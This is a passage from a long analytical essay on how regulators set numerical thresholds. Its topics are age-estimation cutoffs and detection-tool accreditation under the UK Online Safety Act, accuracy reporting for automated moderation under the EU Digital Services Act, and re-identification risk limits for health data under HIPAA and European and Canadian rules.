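Raising the cutoff from 18 to 25 keeps out nearly all 16-year-olds, but 95% of 20-year-olds must prove their age some other way. This is a small nuisance for someone with a passport at hand, but people without documents may lose access to legal material, and others may not want to send identification to a pornography site.

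Retries can undo part of the benefit. If errors were independent from one photograph to the next, a 16-year-old facing a cutoff of 18 would have a 58% chance of passing within three attempts. The real increase is smaller because a face that looks old in one picture tends to look old in the next. A site still has to limit attempts, or the rates in the table will understate how many children get in.

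### Measured errors and unequal ones

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests age estimators on government photographs of people whose ages it knows. Its 2024 report covered six programs. On a set of visa photographs, the average size of the error fell from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 years for the best program, and newer software may do better.

An average error of 3.1 years corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.9 years if the errors follow a bell curve. About 1% of 16-year-olds would then pass a cutoff of 25, roughly eight times as many as in the table. A slightly higher average error can therefore mean that many more children are admitted. The share of 16- and 17-year-olds who pass at a site's own cutoff is much more useful to its operator than the average error over all ages.

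NIST also found that errors were almost always larger for women's faces than for men's, and that accuracy varied with image quality and region of birth. Suppose a program overestimates one group's ages by two years on average, with the same three-year spread. At a cutoff of 25, about 1% of that group's 16-year-olds would pass instead of 0.1%. If it underestimates another group's ages by two years, 16% of that group's 30-year-olds would need other proof of age instead of 5%. Raising the cutoff would block more children in the first group but require even more adults in the second to provide other proof. Ofcom's fairness criterion covers both problems but sets no limit on inequality between groups.

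The right cutoff also depends on what happens to users classified as children. Ofcom's *Online Safety* (2026) describes new measures against grooming, under which platforms should prevent strangers from contacting children. A platform that doesn't want to restrict every account this way should use highly effective age checks to identify the accounts that need protection. An adult mistaken for a child can still use the site but can't receive messages from strangers. This does less harm than shutting the adult out, so a higher cutoff is easier to justify.

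### Enforcement so far

In the clearest breaches, a site has no serious age check at all, so Ofcom doesn't have to decide how accurate a check must be. Lewis Silkin's *UK online safety update* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes Ofcom as willing to fine companies that fail to meet core duties, including with daily fines that grow after the original penalty. Companies that don't answer Ofcom risk separate penalties.

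Ofcom has also pursued file-sharing services because abusers can use them to distribute images on a large scale. According to Lewis Silkin, several have introduced hash matching in response, while others have blocked users in the UK. Both count as progress for Ofcom, though abusers elsewhere can still use a blocked site. Neither response has tested what an "appropriate balance" is, which would take a dispute with a company that had set its matching program too loosely or too strictly.

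Age checks will soon have to enforce another age limit. In June 2026 the technology secretary announced a ban on offering social media services to children, which the government plans to apply to under-16s (Kendall, 2026, *June progress statement*). In August an Ofcom official reminded companies that the plan did not change their existing obligations (Griffiths, 2026, *Safety duties remain in force and Ofcom expects full compliance*).

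An age limit of 16 is harder to enforce with facial age estimation than a limit of 18. With the three-year spread used above, keeping out 99% of 15-year-olds would require a cutoff at an estimated age of about 22. About 98% of 16-year-olds and 95% of 17-year-olds would then need other proof of age, but people that young can't have credit cards and may have no photo identification.

### Images that nobody has listed

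Hash matching can find only images that someone has already identified. On November 16, 2026, Ofcom decided to recommend that certain services also use technology that detects previously unknown child abuse images. It also extended hash matching for known abuse images to more services, made clear that pornography sites with user uploads should use it, and added hash matching for terrorist content.

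A new image has no known original to match, so a classifier has to estimate whether it shows abuse. This raises most of the difficulties that hash matching avoids. The classifier may have to distinguish an abuse image from a parent's photograph of a child in the bath, or judge whether the person shown is 17 or 19. Given the facial age figures above, the second judgment would probably be unreliable from a face alone.

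Mistakes will also have more serious consequences under the new rules, which require platforms to permanently ban adults they find sharing child abuse images, with exceptions for victims among others (Martin, 2026, *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*). When a wrong decision does more harm, the expected-cost rule calls for a higher cutoff or for human review before the ban.

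The duty to detect new images covers only content that users share publicly. Ofcom said it had no power to regulate people's devices, so it could not require the kind of scanning that Apple had planned. The rules are due to take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them.

Ofcom had also proposed in 2025 that platforms detect fraud automatically, but it dropped this part. Martin reports that Ofcom had "a high degree of confidence" only in tools for detecting child abuse images. It plans to consult on other harms in spring 2027. Ofcom therefore judges whether a technology is accurate enough to recommend, but it doesn't set a minimum accuracy that each company's system must meet.

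### Scores for paperwork

The act uses the phrase "minimum standards of accuracy" in one place, its rules on technology notices. Ofcom can issue these notices to make a company use a particular tool against terrorist content or child sexual exploitation and abuse. For child abuse, a notice can extend to private messages. The tool must first be accredited against these standards, which the government approves on Ofcom's advice.

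The draft in Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology Annex 10* (2026) requires a tool to score at least 80 points out of 100 for "performance metrics", 40 for each other objective, 60 for each of four broader principles and 60 overall. Assessors award these points for the developer's evidence, giving five for a robust and comprehensive answer to a question, one for an answer with notable limitations, and none for an inadequate or misleading one. If the performance objective had five questions, a tool with four full-mark answers and one that scored zero would earn exactly 80.

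The draft requires developers to report the tool's false-positive rate and show that the tool works and suits its intended setting, but it sets no maximum for that rate. A tool that wrongly flags one innocent file in a thousand and another that wrongly flags one in a million could both receive full marks for thorough testing.

The government published the final standards on September 4, 2026, according to the notice *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026). By mid-November, Ofcom had not announced any accredited tools, so it could not yet order a company to use one.

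### Should there be a number?

Ofcom asked in its December 2024 *Technology Notices consultation* whether it should rely on an audit of developers' evidence or add independent performance tests. It chose the audit alone in May 2026, without mandatory independent testing, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026).

Several of those consulted had wanted firmer testing standards. The National Crime Agency suggested test collections with a stated ratio of illegal to harmless material, and said that using the same collection for every tool could build trust. Videntifier, which makes matching software, wanted a standard test database. Google instead asked for flexibility about which measurements to submit.

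Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology Annex 7* (2026) says that tools work in different settings and that Ofcom won't know where a tool will be used when accrediting it. Ofcom would consider the particular service, and might commission tests on it, before issuing a notice. Ofcom also argues that a compulsory database would not guarantee honest results, because there is no straightforward way to tell whether a developer has manipulated a test.

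The first reply is a good argument against imposing one cutoff on every service, as the examples of the file-sharing site and the family photo service illustrate. It is a weaker argument against setting a maximum error rate on a common test, because a company could still choose a stricter setting for its own users. The second reply applies to tests that developers run themselves, so it supports the independent testing that Ofcom decided against.

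Very few organisations may lawfully hold child abuse images, which remains a practical obstacle. For this reason, Apple could not build its own list of hashes, and Ofcom accepts that developers may lack access to suitable data. A numerical standard could also become a target, as happened with the four-fifths rule, and a developer might tune a tool to pass the test without making it better at finding new material.

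The case for a numerical limit is stronger for age checks, because testing them requires only photographs of people whose ages are known. NIST already runs such tests. Ofcom could require, for example, that no more than 1% of 17-year-olds pass. If the software's errors had a standard deviation of three years, a site could meet this limit with a cutoff of about 24. With errors as large as those NIST measured in 2024, it would need a cutoff of about 26. Companies could still choose the software and the cutoff, but Ofcom would have to state publicly how many children it is prepared to let through.

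## Reporting the accuracy of automated moderation under EU law

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report how accurate their moderation software is but, like the UK's Online Safety Act, sets no minimum accuracy. Under Article 15, all but the smallest online services must report at least once a year on their automated moderation, including "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report every six months and give the indicators separately for each official EU language.

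With reliable error rates, an outsider could judge a platform's threshold by its results without knowing the threshold itself. But the Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, does not define accuracy.

### Why accuracy misleads

In statistics, accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct, including decisions to leave a post alone. In the earlier example, where 1% of a million posts are prohibited, a system that removes nothing is 99% accurate. The looser cutoff scores lower, at 98.8%, even though it catches 80% of threats.

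A platform could report precision or recall instead, but it would still have to decide several things that the act leaves open:

- It could test the classifier on all visible posts or only on those that users have reported.
- It could ask lawyers whether the posts are illegal, or ask its own moderators whether they break the platform's rules.
- If it labels posts at one threshold and deletes them at another, it could report the error rates for either.

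The choice of posts alone can greatly change the measured precision. At the looser cutoff, precision is 45% across all posts. If 30% of the posts users report are prohibited, and the classifier has the same error rates on reported posts as on all posts, its precision on reported posts is 97%.

### The case for recall

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, argue that platforms should report both precision and recall. They start from the EU's AI Act, which also requires "accuracy" without defining it. The AI Act drew on guidelines from an expert group, which warned in a footnote that accuracy is only one measure and may not suit every application. Wei and colleagues interpret "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act the same way.

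They connect precision with freedom of expression under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, because a wrongful removal interferes with that right. They connect recall with protection from discrimination, because a missed post can leave people exposed to it. A combined score such as F1 would not show whether a platform removes too much or too little. The Charter also protects the freedom to conduct a business, so measuring precision and recall must not cost too much.

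A footnote to guidelines for another law is weak authority. The argument from rights is better, although the metrics only loosely match the rights. Precision measures the share of removals that are correct, not how much permitted speech a platform suppresses. A filter that removes ten posts a year, five of them wrongly, has a precision of 50% but hardly restricts anyone. Recall reflects missed posts, many of which are scams or spam rather than discrimination. Still, precision and recall together describe the trade-off that a threshold makes, which accuracy does not.

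### Estimating what a filter missed

Precision is fairly cheap to estimate, because people can recheck a random sample of removals. Recall requires an estimate of the prohibited posts still online, which may be scattered among millions of others. Write p for the share of visible posts that are prohibited. To estimate p to within 20% of its value, with 95% confidence, annotators must label about

n = (1.96 / 0.2)² × (1 − p) / p

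randomly chosen posts. That means about 9,500 posts if p is 1%, and 96,000 if p is 0.1%. Narrowing the margin from 20% to 5% takes 16 times as many.

Wei and colleagues reduce the work with stratified sampling. A second classifier scores all the visible posts and sorts them into bins by score. Annotators label a random sample from each bin, and the estimate of p is the average of the bins' shares, weighted by the bins' sizes. Further labels help most in bins that are large or that mix prohibited and permitted posts, so annotators first label a small pilot sample to identify those bins.

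Suppose 1% of a million visible posts are prohibited. The classifier puts 100,000 posts in a high-scoring bin, where 8.2% are prohibited, and the rest in a low-scoring bin, where 0.2% are. If the labels are divided optimally between the bins, annotators need about 4,400 labels instead of 9,500, including 1,800 in the high-scoring bin. A poor classifier would save less work, but it would not bias the estimate, because people still decide which posts are prohibited.

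The number of missed posts is p times the number of visible posts. The number of correct removals is precision times the total number of removals. Recall is the number of correct removals divided by the sum of correct removals and missed posts.

The researchers ran a simulation on about 1.7 million comments from news sites, 5.9% of them toxic. Their crude filter removed any comment containing one of ten keywords. It had a precision of 58% and a recall of only 33%, but its accuracy was nearly 95%. Removing nothing would have been 94% accurate. The best versions of stratified sampling needed about half as many labels as random sampling. Estimating the share of missed comments to within 20% placed recall between 29% and 38%.

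The correct answers in this test also depended on a cutoff. A comment counted as toxic if at least half of its annotators called it toxic, and a stricter requirement would have left fewer toxic comments for the filter to miss.

### Six Reddit forums

Wei and colleagues then tried the method on real moderation. They looked for personal attacks in six Reddit forums, using data from December 2022, and labelled 400 visible comments from each.

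| Forum | Personal attacks among visible comments | Comments removed | Upper limit on recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/politics | 7.0% | 0.8% | 10% |
| r/AskReddit | 4.8% | 0.7% | 13% |
| r/wow | 4.3% | 0.8% | 15% |
| r/pcmasterrace | 4.0% | 0.9% | 18% |
| r/sex | 3.0% | 2.1% | 41% |
| r/legaladvice | 1.5% | 7.7% | 84% |

The last column gives upper limits because the researchers lacked complete records of removed comments and counted every removal as a personal attack. This matters most for r/legaladvice, where moderators also remove many off-topic comments. If only one in ten removals there was a personal attack, recall would be about 34%. The data also combined automatic removals with removals by moderators, but Article 15 concerns only the automatic ones.

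The published margins of error look too narrow. For r/legaladvice, the study puts the share of attacks between 1.25% and 1.75%, which is within 17% of the estimate. By its own calculation, even a 20% margin would require about 5,000 labels, and it had 400. The result for r/politics is more secure, since recall there would still be below 15% if the margin were four times as wide.

Stratified sampling would reduce the number of labels needed in these forums by 15% to 42%, even though the researchers trained the sorting classifier on comments from a different forum. A company of Reddit's size could manage a few thousand labels per forum.

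### What platforms reported in 2026

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* introduced a standard template in which platforms must report the accuracy, precision and recall of each type of moderation system and describe how they calculated the figures. The largest platforms first used it in reports published in early 2026, which covered the second half of 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared eight platforms' reports.

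| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of prohibited items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | Under 1% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
| YouTube, users' content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | About 1% |
| YouTube, ads | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | About 59% |

The platforms did not report the last column. If a platform's three figures all describe the same set of items, and s is the share of those items that are prohibited, then

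1 − accuracy = s × [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) / precision]

and one can solve for s. The results suggest that the platforms tested very different things.

Facebook's figures are consistent with a test on ordinary posts, few of which were prohibited. Its software missed nearly half of the prohibited posts, but its accuracy still rounded to 100%.

TikTok's figures imply a test set made up almost entirely of prohibited material. A likely explanation is that TikTok counted only the violating content it eventually caught. Its recall would then be the share of catches made by software, and posts that nobody caught would not count as misses. According to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, TikTok said that automated systems had acted on 93.8% of violating content without prior human review, and that 97.6% of those decisions were later confirmed. These percentages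 match its recall and precision. TikTok may have been led to this method by the wording of the template, which calls for recall "for automatically removed content", although recall depends on what a system fails to remove.

For the first half of 2025, TikTok (2025) defined accuracy differently and reported a single "accuracy rate" of 99.2%. The drop to 91.8% six months later is therefore not evidence that its software got worse.

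YouTube's figures for users' content are nearly identical to those of a system that removes nothing. About 1% of items were prohibited and the software caught about one in 700 of them, yet its accuracy was 98.9%. YouTube's automated systems surely find more than that, so the company probably counted only a narrow class of automatic decisions.

Snapchat's reported figures cannot all describe the same set of posts. A precision of 94% and a recall of 95% imply an accuracy of at least about 89%, but Snapchat reported 84%. It may have averaged figures from different systems.

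Comparing platforms by language is also difficult. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages, X covered seven, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Snapchat reported by country instead, saying that it generally does not track the language of content.

The template has no field for a threshold. It requires only a "qualitative description of the parameters", which a platform can give without stating a number. Facebook's report shows that the company's thresholds favour precision over recall, but not what recall would be if the company accepted a precision of 90%. Facebook would have to publish error rates at several thresholds to show that.

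### Audits and access to data

The act also requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor assesses whether the company has met its duties and must explain anything it could not examine. The auditor can confirm that Facebook calculated its 52% correctly, but the act sets no standard for deciding whether 52% is too low.

Davy writes in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that the first audit reports do not yet address in any depth how to measure the effectiveness of moderation. KPMG (2026) found that the shopping platform Temu and the pornography site XNXX, which the Commission designated as very large platforms in 2024, had not published audit reports by December 2025.

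Vetted researchers can now ask the largest platforms for internal data to study risks to society. Davy, a former data scientist on a company's trust and safety team, thinks these requests could reveal the precision and recall figures that companies already calculate internally. In 2019, independent experts commissioned by Facebook asked it to publish such figures. Facebook replied that ambiguous cases would complicate them, although it already used them internally. The data access procedure depends on researchers knowing what to ask for.

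### Millions of statements of reasons

When a platform restricts a post, it must tell the user why and send a copy of this "statement of reasons", with personal details removed, to a public database. The eight platforms sent 630 million statements for the second half of 2025. Each statement records the grounds for the decision and whether software detected the post or decided what to do with it. Outsiders cannot trace a statement to a particular post, so they cannot use the database to check whether a decision was right.

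Researchers can use the DSA Transparency Database to check the platforms' other reports. Trujillo and colleagues compared the two sources' counts of actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their terms of service. Facebook's totals differed by about 7%. YouTube reported 30 million such actions, but the database contained only 170,000. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked none of their statements in the database as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its statements as involving no automation, even though it had usually acted on the day the content appeared.

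The comparison does not show which source is wrong, or whether a platform left some actions out of both, but the contradictions give regulators specific questions to ask. *Trading nuance for scale?* makes this point about an earlier version of the discrepancy at X.

### What appeals can reveal

Users can complain to the platform about a restriction, and people who report illegal content can complain if the platform leaves it up. Platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions in two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Users can also go to independent dispute bodies, whose decisions do not bind the platform. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases involving major platforms and overturned 52% of the platforms' decisions in resolved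 disputes.

A platform can have a reversal rate of 52% even if far fewer than half of its moderation decisions are wrong. Suppose it removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them by mistake. If 20% of the wrongly removed posts are appealed, along with 2% of the others, it receives 38 appeals, of which 20 are justified. If it grants those 20, its reversal rate is 53%, although only 10% of removals were mistakes. Dividing successful appeals by all removals would put the error rate at 2%, which is far too low.

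Davy describes the same difficulty with real figures. In late 2024, Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in one quarter, to 66.6 million. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled, so wrongful removals had probably increased. Nobody outside Meta could say by how much, because some groups of people are more likely to appeal than others.

Rulings made by default distort the rates further. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that rules on moderation disputes, reported overturning more than three-quarters of the decisions it ruled on in its first report. According to TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*, some of these rulings went to users only because the platform had not sent the disputed content.

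Appeals mostly reveal false positives. A user whose post is removed receives a notice and has a reason to object, but the writer of a threat that the filter missed will not complain. Someone else has to see the threat, report it, learn that the platform has refused to act and then challenge the refusal. A threat in a closed group of sympathetic readers may never be reported. A platform could therefore reduce reversals by raising its removal threshold, and few of the additional misses would lead to appeals.

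People who do challenge a platform's refusal to remove content often win. Appeals Centre Europe accepts disputes about content that platforms have left up, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). In more than two-thirds of its decisions about hate speech, it found that platforms had left up posts that broke the platforms' own rules, as The Register's *EU moderation watchdog says social media giants hate taking down hate speech* reports. This figure is not an estimate of recall, because it covers only disputed posts. Among disputes brought by civil society groups, the Appeals Centre knew of only "a handful" in which the platform had acted on its ruling.

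### Should a human have to be involved?

The act lets software make the first decision alone but requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints. For first decisions, it is more permissive than Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects.

*Platforms on the hook?* (Vargas Penagos, 2025) reviews the arguments for and against more human involvement in moderation. Supporters argue that software misjudges context, learns prejudices from its training data and does worse on material unlike anything in that data. Opponents argue that platforms receive far more material than people can read, and that reading the worst of it can traumatise them. People are also slow and biased, and they disagree. For example, Meta's systems flagged a video of a Pakistani politician's speech 45 times because he called for officials, himself included, to be hanged.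 One reviewer thought the video broke the rules and another disagreed. Experts at the company decided to leave it up, and the Oversight Board agreed.

Vargas Penagos also discusses legal scholars Griffin and Stallman's view that the best reasons to involve people under the act are to improve decisions and to give users explanations they can understand. Adding a person just for accountability is unnecessary, because the act already makes the platform answerable.

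By that standard, requiring a person to approve every automatic removal would be a poor use of people's time. TikTok removed about 112 million items in the second half of 2025. If software removed 94% of them and each check took 30 seconds, reviewing them would take about 875,000 hours, or the work of nearly 1,000 full-time employees over those six months. The reviewers would mostly confirm correct removals and would never see the posts the software missed. At the same speed, labelling the 9,500 random posts needed to estimate a 1% share of missed violations would take about 80 hours, although covering each language and policy separately would multiply that figure.

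Meta cut its moderators for the EU from about 7,700 in March 2026 to 5,900 by August as it shifted work to AI (Drecksler, 2026). It also plans to use AI to help measure how much prohibited content people see, which could make its error rates less reliable. Wei and colleagues insist on human labels because a classifier's own mistakes would bias the estimate. If one model both moderates posts and labels the test sample, a threat it mistakes for a joke will stay online and also count as a correct decision.

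## How small a risk of identification counts as anonymous

A hospital that releases patient records rarely learns whether anyone has identified the patients, so it has to estimate the risk in advance. In the United States, the privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) stops restricting health data once the data no longer identify anyone. Hospitals and insurers can meet this standard by removing a fixed list of details, or by having an expert determine that the risk of identification is "very small".

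The score here is the re-identification risk, the probability that someone could link a record to a named person. If the risk is above the threshold, the data holder makes the record vaguer or deletes it.

### A list or an expert

The fixed list, known as Safe Harbor, has 18 kinds of identifier, from names and phone numbers to fingerprints and full-face photographs. eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information* sets cutoffs for some of them. A hospital may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code only if the area they cover has more than 20,000 people, and must otherwise replace them with 000. It must shorten dates to the year and put everyone over 89 into a single group aged 90 or older. It also must not actually know of a way to identify someone from what is left.

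Applying the list greatly reduces the risk of identification. The US health department's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012) cites an estimate that the combination of full date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code is unique for more than half of US residents. Cutting the date to the year and the ZIP code to three digits lowers the figure to about 0.04%, which is still more than 100,000 people.

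But the Safe Harbor list does not cover occupation or ethnicity, which can narrow the search further. Safe Harbor also works badly when outsiders know who is in the data, according to *Sharing Clinical Trial Data*, a 2015 report from the Institute of Medicine. If a neighbour knows that Bob, born in 1965, took part in a trial at the local clinic, and only one record fits, the neighbour can tell which record is his. The 20,000 cutoff can also reveal the area it is meant to hide. New Hampshire has only one three-digit ZIP code area that small, so "000" in records from that state means 036.

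The second route relies much more on judgment. The expert must find that the anticipated recipient has only a very small chance of identifying anyone, even by combining the data with other reasonably available information. HHS declined to set a universal number for this test because the risk from the same data depends on the setting. For example, a voter list with names and birth dates was free in North Carolina but cost more than $15,000 in Wisconsin, so the same patient records were easier to identify in North Carolina. The expert defines "very small" for each case and must show the analysis to the regulator on request. Experts need no particular degree or licence. Some put an expiry date on their findings because computers improve and more personal data becomes available.

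### One divided by the size of the group

To calculate the risk of identification, experts first separate direct identifiers, such as names, from indirect ones, such as age, sex and country. They remove the direct identifiers or replace them with codes. Researchers usually need the indirect ones, which identify people only in combination.

Records with the same indirect identifiers form a group. Someone who knows that a patient is in the data, and knows the patient's indirect identifiers, has a 1/k chance of picking the right record from a group of k. Data is "k-anonymous" if every group has at least k records.

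The table applies this to an invented trial with 60 patients. The last column gives the risk if the company deletes the country from every record, which merges some of the groups.

| Patients | Records | Risk | Risk without country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women 50–59, Germany | 15 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Women 50–59, Austria | 2 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Men 50–59, Germany | 12 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Women 60–69, Germany | 11 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
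| Women 60–69, Austria | 6 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Men 60–69, Germany | 8 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Men 60–69, Austria | 5 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Man 80–89, Germany | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

EU and Canadian drug regulators recommend a threshold of 0.09, which they treat as a minimum group of 11. At first, 22 of the 60 records are over the threshold. Deleting all 22 would remove every Austrian patient. Deleting the country from the records instead would leave only the man in his eighties over the threshold, but readers could no longer compare the two countries' results. The company could delete his record or put him in a group of men aged 60 and over. Either way, readers would lose the trial's only evidence about how the drug affects someone his age.

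Even in a group of 11 or more, private facts about a person can be revealed without anyone finding his record. If all 12 men in their fifties in a trial stopped taking the drug because of depression, anyone who knows that a particular man of 55 took part learns that he did too. Methods exist to prevent such inferences, but *Sharing Clinical Trial Data* notes that privacy laws define the problem as identification, and that data holders have rarely used these methods because they damage the data so much.

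### The assumed attacker

Without the country, the average risk across the 60 records is 0.083, which is below the threshold even though the oldest man is easy to find. For public releases, the European Medicines Agency, the EU's drug regulator, therefore advises companies to measure the maximum risk, meaning the risk of the most exposed record. One attacker it considers is an academic who wants to embarrass the company by identifying any one patient, and who would therefore target the man in his eighties. The agency also considers firms with a financial motive, reporters looking for a celebrity, and readers who happen to recognise someone they know.

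If only approved researchers can see the data, *Sharing Clinical Trial Data* considers average risk more suitable, provided that no group is smaller than three. Experts can also multiply the risk by the chance of an attack. In 2012, 27% of American health care organisations reported a data breach in the previous year. For a patient in a group of three, the risk from a breach would be 0.27 × 0.33, or about 0.09. So a patient in a group of three whose data is held at a research institute faces about the same risk as one in a group of 11 whose data is on a public website, where experts assume that an attack will happen.

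The calculated risk also depends on which people the expert counts. Health Canada's *Public Release of Clinical Information* lets companies choose whether to count the patients in the trial, the patients in similar trials, or all patients in a geographic area. The two Austrian women in their fifties have a risk of 0.50 if the attacker knows they were in this trial. If the attacker knows only that they were in one of several similar trials, with 40 such women in total, their risk is 0.025. That is below the 0.09 threshold, so the company need not change their records.

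### Where 0.09 came from

The figure of 0.09 goes back to a rule about tables. CMS, the agency that runs the US public health insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid, does not let researchers publish any count from 1 to 10, or figures from which a reader could calculate one. The smallest count above zero that they may publish is therefore 11, and 1 ÷ 11 is about 0.09. ResDAC's *CMS Cell Size Suppression Policy* (2024) gives the example of a procedure performed on 2,690 patients, six of them aged 85 or over. Merging those six with the 94 patients aged 80 to 84 hides the small count, whereas leaving them out would let a reader calculate it by subtracting the other age groups from the total. CMS had this rule by January 2009. The policy explains that small counts could identify people, but not why the minimum is 11.

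*Sharing Clinical Trial Data* lists this rule among many precedents. The most common minimum group size was 5, some public health offices used 3, and the highest was 25. The report arranged the usual values on a scale from 3, for data shared with highly trusted recipients, to 20, for data that anyone can download. The European Medicines Agency cited this report and "available precedents" when it recommended a maximum risk of 0.09 for public release and called it conservative, but the report's minimum of 20 corresponds to a stricter maximum of 0.05. In the invented trial, a minimum of 20 would force the company to delete country and either sex or age.

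Health Canada then adopted 0.09 because it matched the European figure and other thresholds for public data. But it was interpreting a different legal phrase, the Canadian courts' test of whether there is a "serious possibility" of identifying someone. Health Canada and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) now share a reporting form. Under the EMA's *Anonymisation Report Form Instructions* (2024), companies state their target and the remaining risk, and must justify any departure from the guidance.

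Other Canadian authorities chose differently. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Privacy Implementation Notice 2020-03* (2020) advises federal institutions that no minimum cell size suits every release, and imposes none. Ontario's privacy commissioner suggested risk thresholds of 0.1, 0.075 or 0.05, depending on how badly a disclosure would invade someone's privacy, according to *A proposed de-identification framework for a cohort of children*.

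Researchers have since cited the regulators to justify the threshold. *Advancing data science in drug development through an innovative computational framework* (2021) supports its threshold by reporting that the European and Canadian agencies use 0.09. *Assessing Local Differential Privacy for Compliance with the Personal Data Protection Law* (2026) also adopts 0.09, and wrongly states that the HIPAA rule set numerical thresholds. Khaled El Emam, who wrote the Institute of Medicine's appendix on the subject with Bradley Malin, runs a laboratory that often gets questions about the threshold. The laboratory answers them in ehealthinformation.ca's *Re-identification risk threshold literature review*, which refers readers to a list of precedents and a later ISO standard.

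Long use of a threshold is some evidence that it is safe. *Sharing Clinical Trial Data* cites a systematic review of known attacks, which found that they succeeded at a high rate only where data holders had removed too little information or had not followed good practice. But people who identify patients for private reasons don't publish their results, so known attacks are a poor measure of how often anonymization fails. Precedent also doesn't explain why a trial of eye drops and a trial of HIV treatment should have the same threshold. The expected-cost rule would require a lower one for HIV, where exposure does more harm. The European Medicines Agency's guidance tells companies to consider how badly a disclosure would invade patients' privacy, but recommends the same threshold to all of them. *Analysis of clinical reports published in the context of Policy 0070*, the agency's review of early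 submissions, lists "limited confidence" in assumptions that included the threshold.

A risk of 0.09, or about one chance in 11, is not very small in everyday language. If a company published 1,100 records in groups of exactly 11 with the same indirect identifiers, an attacker who knew every patient's name and those identifiers could match about 100 records to the right patients by guessing. People defend the threshold by arguing that real attackers know far less.

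### An attack on one report

Branson, Good and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the re-identification risk of a clinical study report*, tested that defence. One team anonymised a report on an eye-drop trial so that the estimated risk was at most 0.09. A separate firm then tried to identify the 500 American patients, using social media, death records, voter lists and requests to public agencies. It found six possible matches, all with low confidence, and spent about 24 hours on each.

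Nobody could check the six suspected matches, because the drug company did not have the patients' names. In earlier studies, about 23% of suspected matches were correct. At that rate, one or two of the six would be correct, which is about 0.3% of the patients.

The result suggests that the real risk was far below 9%, at least for this report. Versions with looser thresholds might have been just as safe, but the researchers did not attack any, so the result does not show that 0.09 is the right threshold. Some of the researchers worked for Novartis, which then owned the trial's sponsor, or had ties to Privacy Analytics, the company that anonymised the report.

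Few companies were using the number at the time. According to Branson and colleagues, only 10% of the submissions published under the European policy had measured the risk numerically. Another 61% had rated it in words such as "low" or "high", and the rest needed no anonymisation. On the 2024 form, numbers are preferred, and companies must justify using words instead.

### What the threshold costs researchers

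Pilgram, Meurers and colleagues (2024), in *The Costs of Anonymization*, measured the loss from anonymisation on records of 5,217 German patients with chronic kidney disease. Six of the 70 variables could help identify someone: age, sex, height, weight, body mass index and whether the patient had had a kidney biopsy. Before anonymisation, 98% of the records had a combination of these six values that no other record shared.

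The researchers then made 200 anonymised versions and repeated a published analysis on each. In a version meant for general use, a mild setting preserved about 88% of the data's detail, and a strict one, with groups of at least 33, preserved 68%. The published results were preserved much better. Even at the strict setting, the confidence intervals from the anonymised data overlapped with the originals by more than 96% on average.

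That average makes the results look better than they are, because it includes analyses of variables that the researchers had not changed and leaves out age, height, weight and body mass index, which they had converted into ranges. A doctor studying how kidney disease progresses between the ages of 62 and 67 could find the data useless. Still, the study gives a better reason for a threshold near 0.09 than precedent does. Lowering the maximum risk from 0.5 to 0.09 removed relatively little detail for the privacy gained, while lowering it further to 0.03 removed more. Another data set might have a different turning point.

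The loss also depends on whether the people anonymizing the data know how researchers will use it. Pilgram and colleagues got better results at the same level of privacy when they kept body mass index, which the published analysis needed, and removed height and weight.

### The census and its epsilon

The US Census Bureau stopped making assumptions about what an attacker knows. Federal law forbids it to publish data from which anyone can identify a particular person's answers, but sets no numerical limit on the risk. For the 2010 census, the Bureau protected people partly by swapping some households' records between places. It later tried to reconstruct individual records from its own published tables, and reported that it could correctly link about 52 million people, or 17% of the population, to names in commercial data. Some demographers objected that guessing would have produced many of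 the same matches.

For 2020 the Bureau adopted differential privacy, which adds random noise to published counts. A block with 12 Hispanic adults might appear to have 10 or 15. The parameter epsilon (ε) limits how much the published results can depend on any one person. If M is the noisy procedure, D and D′ are two data sets that differ only in one person's record, and S is any set of possible results, then

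Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

With a small epsilon, the results would be almost as likely if one person had given different answers, so they reveal little about that person, whatever else the attacker knows. A smaller epsilon also makes the results less accurate. For a single count, a common version of the method adds a typical error of about 1/epsilon, or about 10 people when epsilon is 0.1.

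The Bureau published test versions based on 2010 data so that users could see the effect. State officials, researchers and civil rights groups complained that counts for small places and minority groups were too inaccurate for uses such as drawing electoral districts. The Bureau raised epsilon in successive versions.

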